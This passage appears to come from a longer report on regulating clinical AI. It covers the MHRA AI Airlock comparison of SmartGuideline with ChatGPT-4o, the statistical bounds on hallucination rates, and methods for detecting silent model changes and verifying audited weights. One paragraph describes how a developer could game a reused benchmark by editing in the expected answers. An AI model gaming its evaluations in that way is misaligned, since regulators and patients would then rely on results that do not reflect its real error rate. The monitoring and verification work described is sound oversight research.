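The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a test of answers from SmartGuideline, a retrieval system, in the first AI Airlock pilot. SmartGuideline, made by AutoMedica, answers clinicians' questions from NICE guidance and part of the British National Formulary (BNF), a standard UK drug reference. AutoMedica compared it with ChatGPT-4o, which had no access to those documents.

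Licensed UK doctors received random questions based on the guidance and answered them with one of the two systems, without knowing which. Reviewers then checked every answer by hand for hallucinations and counted omissions, which the study defined as giving no answer or claiming to lack information that was available.

| | First round: SmartGuideline | First round: ChatGPT-4o | Second round: SmartGuideline | Second round: ChatGPT-4o |
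|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 413 | 80 | 436 | 436 |
| Hallucinations | 0 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 | 23 (5.3%) |
| Omissions | 35 (8.5%) | 0 | 5 (1.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |

(The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives the first-round omissions as 35 of 333, or 10.5%.)

The first version of SmartGuideline had strict safety rules and handled unfamiliar wording poorly. It also lacked the BNF, although many of the questions concerned prescribing. Adding drug data from the BNF improved it considerably, but in the second round it still omitted some answers because of how the questions were phrased. For example, it could list the "signs that indicate need for referral" for venous leg ulcers, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

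The 23 hallucinations make ChatGPT-4o look worse than it was, because only seven involved false statements. Twelve involved correct information that didn't reflect the source material, and eight involved wrong guideline sources, with some answers having more than one fault. A model without the documents can hardly avoid these last two kinds of fault. Even so, if both systems were equally prone to false statements, all seven would come from the same system only about 1.5% of the time.

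AutoMedica also put 1,000 questions to SmartGuideline ten times each and compared the 10,000 responses. The responses scored 94% and 97% on two measures of similarity in meaning, and they varied mostly in phrasing. These results are evidence of consistency but not of accuracy, because a system could give the same outdated rule ten times. Similarity scores can also miss a dangerous difference between two otherwise identical answers, such as a neutrophil threshold for stopping clozapine of 500 in one and 1,000 in the other.

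In a separate session, 19 trainee GPs tried the tool. All found its answers moderately or strongly supported by clinical consensus, and 83% found them at least moderately explainable. More than a quarter saw potential for bias, mainly because of the guidelines themselves.

### How the pilot scored risk

AutoMedica scored risk using ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It rated the likelihood and severity of hallucinations and omissions, then multiplied the highest likelihood rating by the highest severity rating.

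| | Highest likelihood | Highest severity | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline | 2 | 1 | 2 (low) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 3 | 3 | 9 (high) |

SmartGuideline's score depends on giving omissions the lowest severity, on the reasoning that a clinician who receives no answer has nothing wrong to act on. Participants in an MHRA workshop on the pilot questioned this, arguing that missing information can do as much harm as a hallucination, especially when the clinician doesn't know it is missing. If omissions had the same severity as ChatGPT-4o's hallucinations, SmartGuideline would score 6.

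The study's definition also leaves out the most common danger with clozapine, a partly complete answer. If a model replied that pharmacists no longer check blood counts but didn't mention that prescribers should keep testing, the reply would not count as an omission and might not count as a hallucination either.

### Limits of the pilot

AutoMedica tested its own product. MHRA staff did not review the companies' technical files or see the test data, because the Airlock was meant to find gaps in regulation, not to judge whether products comply. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) says the results are a snapshot of continuing validation and the programme is not a route to market. The companies again carried out all the tests and analyses in the second phase, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*.

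The pilot shows that one model with retrieval did better than another without it. It did not include an edited model, or ChatGPT-4o with the same documents, so it can't show how retrieval compares with editing or how much of the benefit came from SmartGuideline's own search method. AutoMedica did not have time to try the approach with other underlying models. No guideline changed during the trial, so it also did not test whether the tool would stop using an outdated rule on the right day.

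The MHRA nevertheless recommended encouraging retrieval in its guidance. It added that developers should test overall safety after any change to the model, in case a fix for hallucinations increases other errors such as omissions.

### How many correct answers are enough?

AutoMedica calculated that it needed 203 answers from each system to distinguish a hallucination rate of zero from a rate of 5%. That sample is large enough to show that SmartGuideline hallucinates less than ChatGPT-4o, but a regulator also needs to know how high SmartGuideline's own rate could be.

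If the true error rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large

| Answers without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 436 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SmartGuideline's result is therefore compatible with a hallucination rate of up to about 0.7%. At that rate, a service that handles 10,000 questions a month would give nearly 70 hallucinated answers a month. To show a rate below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 answers without an error. With one error it would need about 4,740 answers, and with two errors about 6,300.

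The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what users ask. If only 20 of the 436 questions had been about drug doses, the bound for doses would be 13.9%. Repeating a question adds much less information than asking a new one. The 10,000 repeated responses came from only 1,000 questions, so even if someone had graded them all and found no errors, 0.3% would be a safer bound than 0.03%.

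Good systems would also often fail this standard. A system that averages one error in 5,000 answers has one-fifth of the target error rate, but it would answer 3,000 questions without an error only 55% of the time.

### Repeating the test after each update

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If a company edits its model's weights every week and wants to show an error rate below 0.1% each time, it needs 3,000 graded answers a week. At one minute per answer, a clinician would spend 50 hours a week grading.

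A retrieval system can carry over part of an earlier result. Suppose it has passed the test with 3,000 answers, and a new batch of labels then changes the retrieved passages for 3% of the questions users ask. The company grades 150 answers to questions of this kind and finds no errors. The error rate among the affected questions is then at most 2%, and the overall rate is at most

0.1% + 3% × 2% = 0.16%

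Because this combines two 95% bounds, the confidence in the total is about 90%. The bound loosens with each further update, so the company would still have to repeat the full test from time to time.

Pooling a year of weekly tests would give a tighter figure. If all 7,800 answers were correct, the average error rate for newly affected questions would be below 0.04%. This average is useful if the system is likely to behave next week as it did last week. That is a reasonable assumption for an unchanged model reading new labels, but a risky one for a model whose weights are edited sequentially, since it can fail as abruptly as it did with MEMIT.

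A regulator would also need to limit how many times a company can retake the test. A release with an error rate just above 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test with 3,000 questions. If the company could retake the test with new questions each time, it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

If a regulator reuses the same questions, a company can tune its system to pass them. With weight editing, it could insert the expected answers one by one. In its later work on AI for laboratory diagnosis, the MHRA concluded that benchmark data for regulatory assessment must be independent of the manufacturer's development process, and warned of overfitting when the same data are used for both. A regulator could keep some questions secret. It would also have to revise the expected answers, since an answer that gives the current clozapine rule would fail a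 test suite written in 2024.

### When the model changes beneath the index

Anyone can check a retrieval system's index against the register, but the system's answers also depend on the model that reads the documents. A company that rents its model can't inspect it.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators assess a model initially and then assume that the provider keeps serving the same one. To test this, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token of output, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests.

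They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, and only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return the probabilities it needs.

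Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for probabilities. They search for short prompts on which a model is evenly split between two possible first words. Even a tiny change to the weights can then make one of the words disappear from the answers. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. In one case, the provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. A hospital that used this endpoint and missed the notice would have had a new model reading its clozapine labels, even though its index had not changed.

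Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about 52 cents per endpoint a year, which any hospital could afford. An alarm shows only that something changed, so the hospital would then have to repeat its tests. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the researchers tried the method on fine-tuning, random noise and the removal of weights, but not on edits to single facts. ROME and AlphaEdit are designed to leave unrelated outputs unchanged, so an edit about clozapine might not change the responses to the test prompts.

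Answers can also get worse while the model stays the same. Chauvin and Lalanne cite infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. A retrieval system's operator therefore has to keep sampling answers even in weeks when no document has changed.

### Fingerprints for model versions

Advocates of editing can rightly point out that a company that edits an open model holds the weights itself. It can therefore publish a hash of the exact file, run a fixed test suite on it and let the regulator repeat the tests. Until the next update, the regulator can use the hash to confirm that the weights are the ones that passed, without having to interpret them.

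A retrieval product built on a rented model can't offer this, but one whose developers hold the weights can, because the advantage doesn't depend on editing them. AskFDALabel's developers ran Llama on their own machines, and a similar system could have separate hashes for the model, the index, the prompt template and the search software. The model's hash would stay the same through every label update, whereas an edited model would get a new hash each week and need the full test suite again.

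A hash identifies a file but doesn't prove that a company's service is using it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the tests inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a computation and can sign a statement of what it ran. The auditor and the company load the model, the test program and the questions, and the hardware publishes signed results to a public registry. Users can then verify that they are using the audited model. A prototype with Llama 3.1 cost 2.2 times as much to run as ordinary processing on a CPU and 21.7 times as much as ordinary processing on a GPU. That may be acceptable for a weekly test suite but would be expensive for every answer.

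Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use in *Beyond Training*. Ansari estimates that hardware that attests which model gave an answer could be ready in two to three years if regulators required it, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a feature.

### Cryptographic proof of what changed

A company may want to prove that an edit stayed within a limit without revealing the model's weights. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) designed proofs that a new model differs from a trusted one only within a declared limit, and they name regulators among the possible verifiers. The limit can apply to the overall size of the change, the number of weights changed, or the rank of the change.

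Rank is a suitable property to check in weight editing because the change ROME makes to a matrix has rank one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The company first publishes commitments to the old and new matrices, which are codes that fix their contents without revealing them. The proof then treats each matrix as a polynomial, in which the entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, is the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. A rank-one change always factors into a polynomial in X multiplied by a polynomial in Y.

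In the two-dimensional example of ROME, the first edit changed the matrix by [[−1, 0], [1, 0]], which corresponds to the polynomial X − 1. The company commits to the factors X − 1 and 1. The verifier picks a random point, say X = 5 and Y = 7, and checks that the two matrices' polynomials differ there by the product of the factors, which is 4. If the company had also secretly added 1 to the bottom-right weight, the difference would be X − 1 + XY, or 39 at that point. No factor in X multiplied by a factor in Y gives this polynomial, so a false claim would pass only if the verifier happened to pick a point where the two values match. With the very large numbers used in practice, and matrices of up to 4,096 rows and columns, the chance of that is below 1 in 2²⁴³.

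The proof doesn't show that the edit was correct. An edit that produces advice to pharmacists to check blood counts has the same rank as one that produces the opposite advice, and either could damage other answers. Shang and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee correct behaviour and that safety testing remains necessary. The guarantee also weakens as edits accumulate, because 615 edits to one matrix can produce a change of rank 615, and a change of that rank could include much besides the intended edits. A regulator with access to both sets of weights doesn't need cryptography, because it can find the change by subtracting one set from the other.

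The researchers tested a prototype on artificial data and GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the method is not ready for a commercial drug system. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that proofs about individual answers had reached larger models, with 13 billion weights. But Chauvin and colleagues report that each proof took several minutes to generate, which is too slow for a pharmacist at the counter.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to what a drug regulator would want. It describes a proof that a model was trained from a public base model, by a declared procedure, on a fixed dataset, which could be the current FDA labels. *ZKPROV* (2025) would link a particular answer to a model trained on such a dataset. Both would establish what the model was trained on, but a model trained on the right text can still fail to apply it, as GPT-4o's answers about the RSV vaccine showed.
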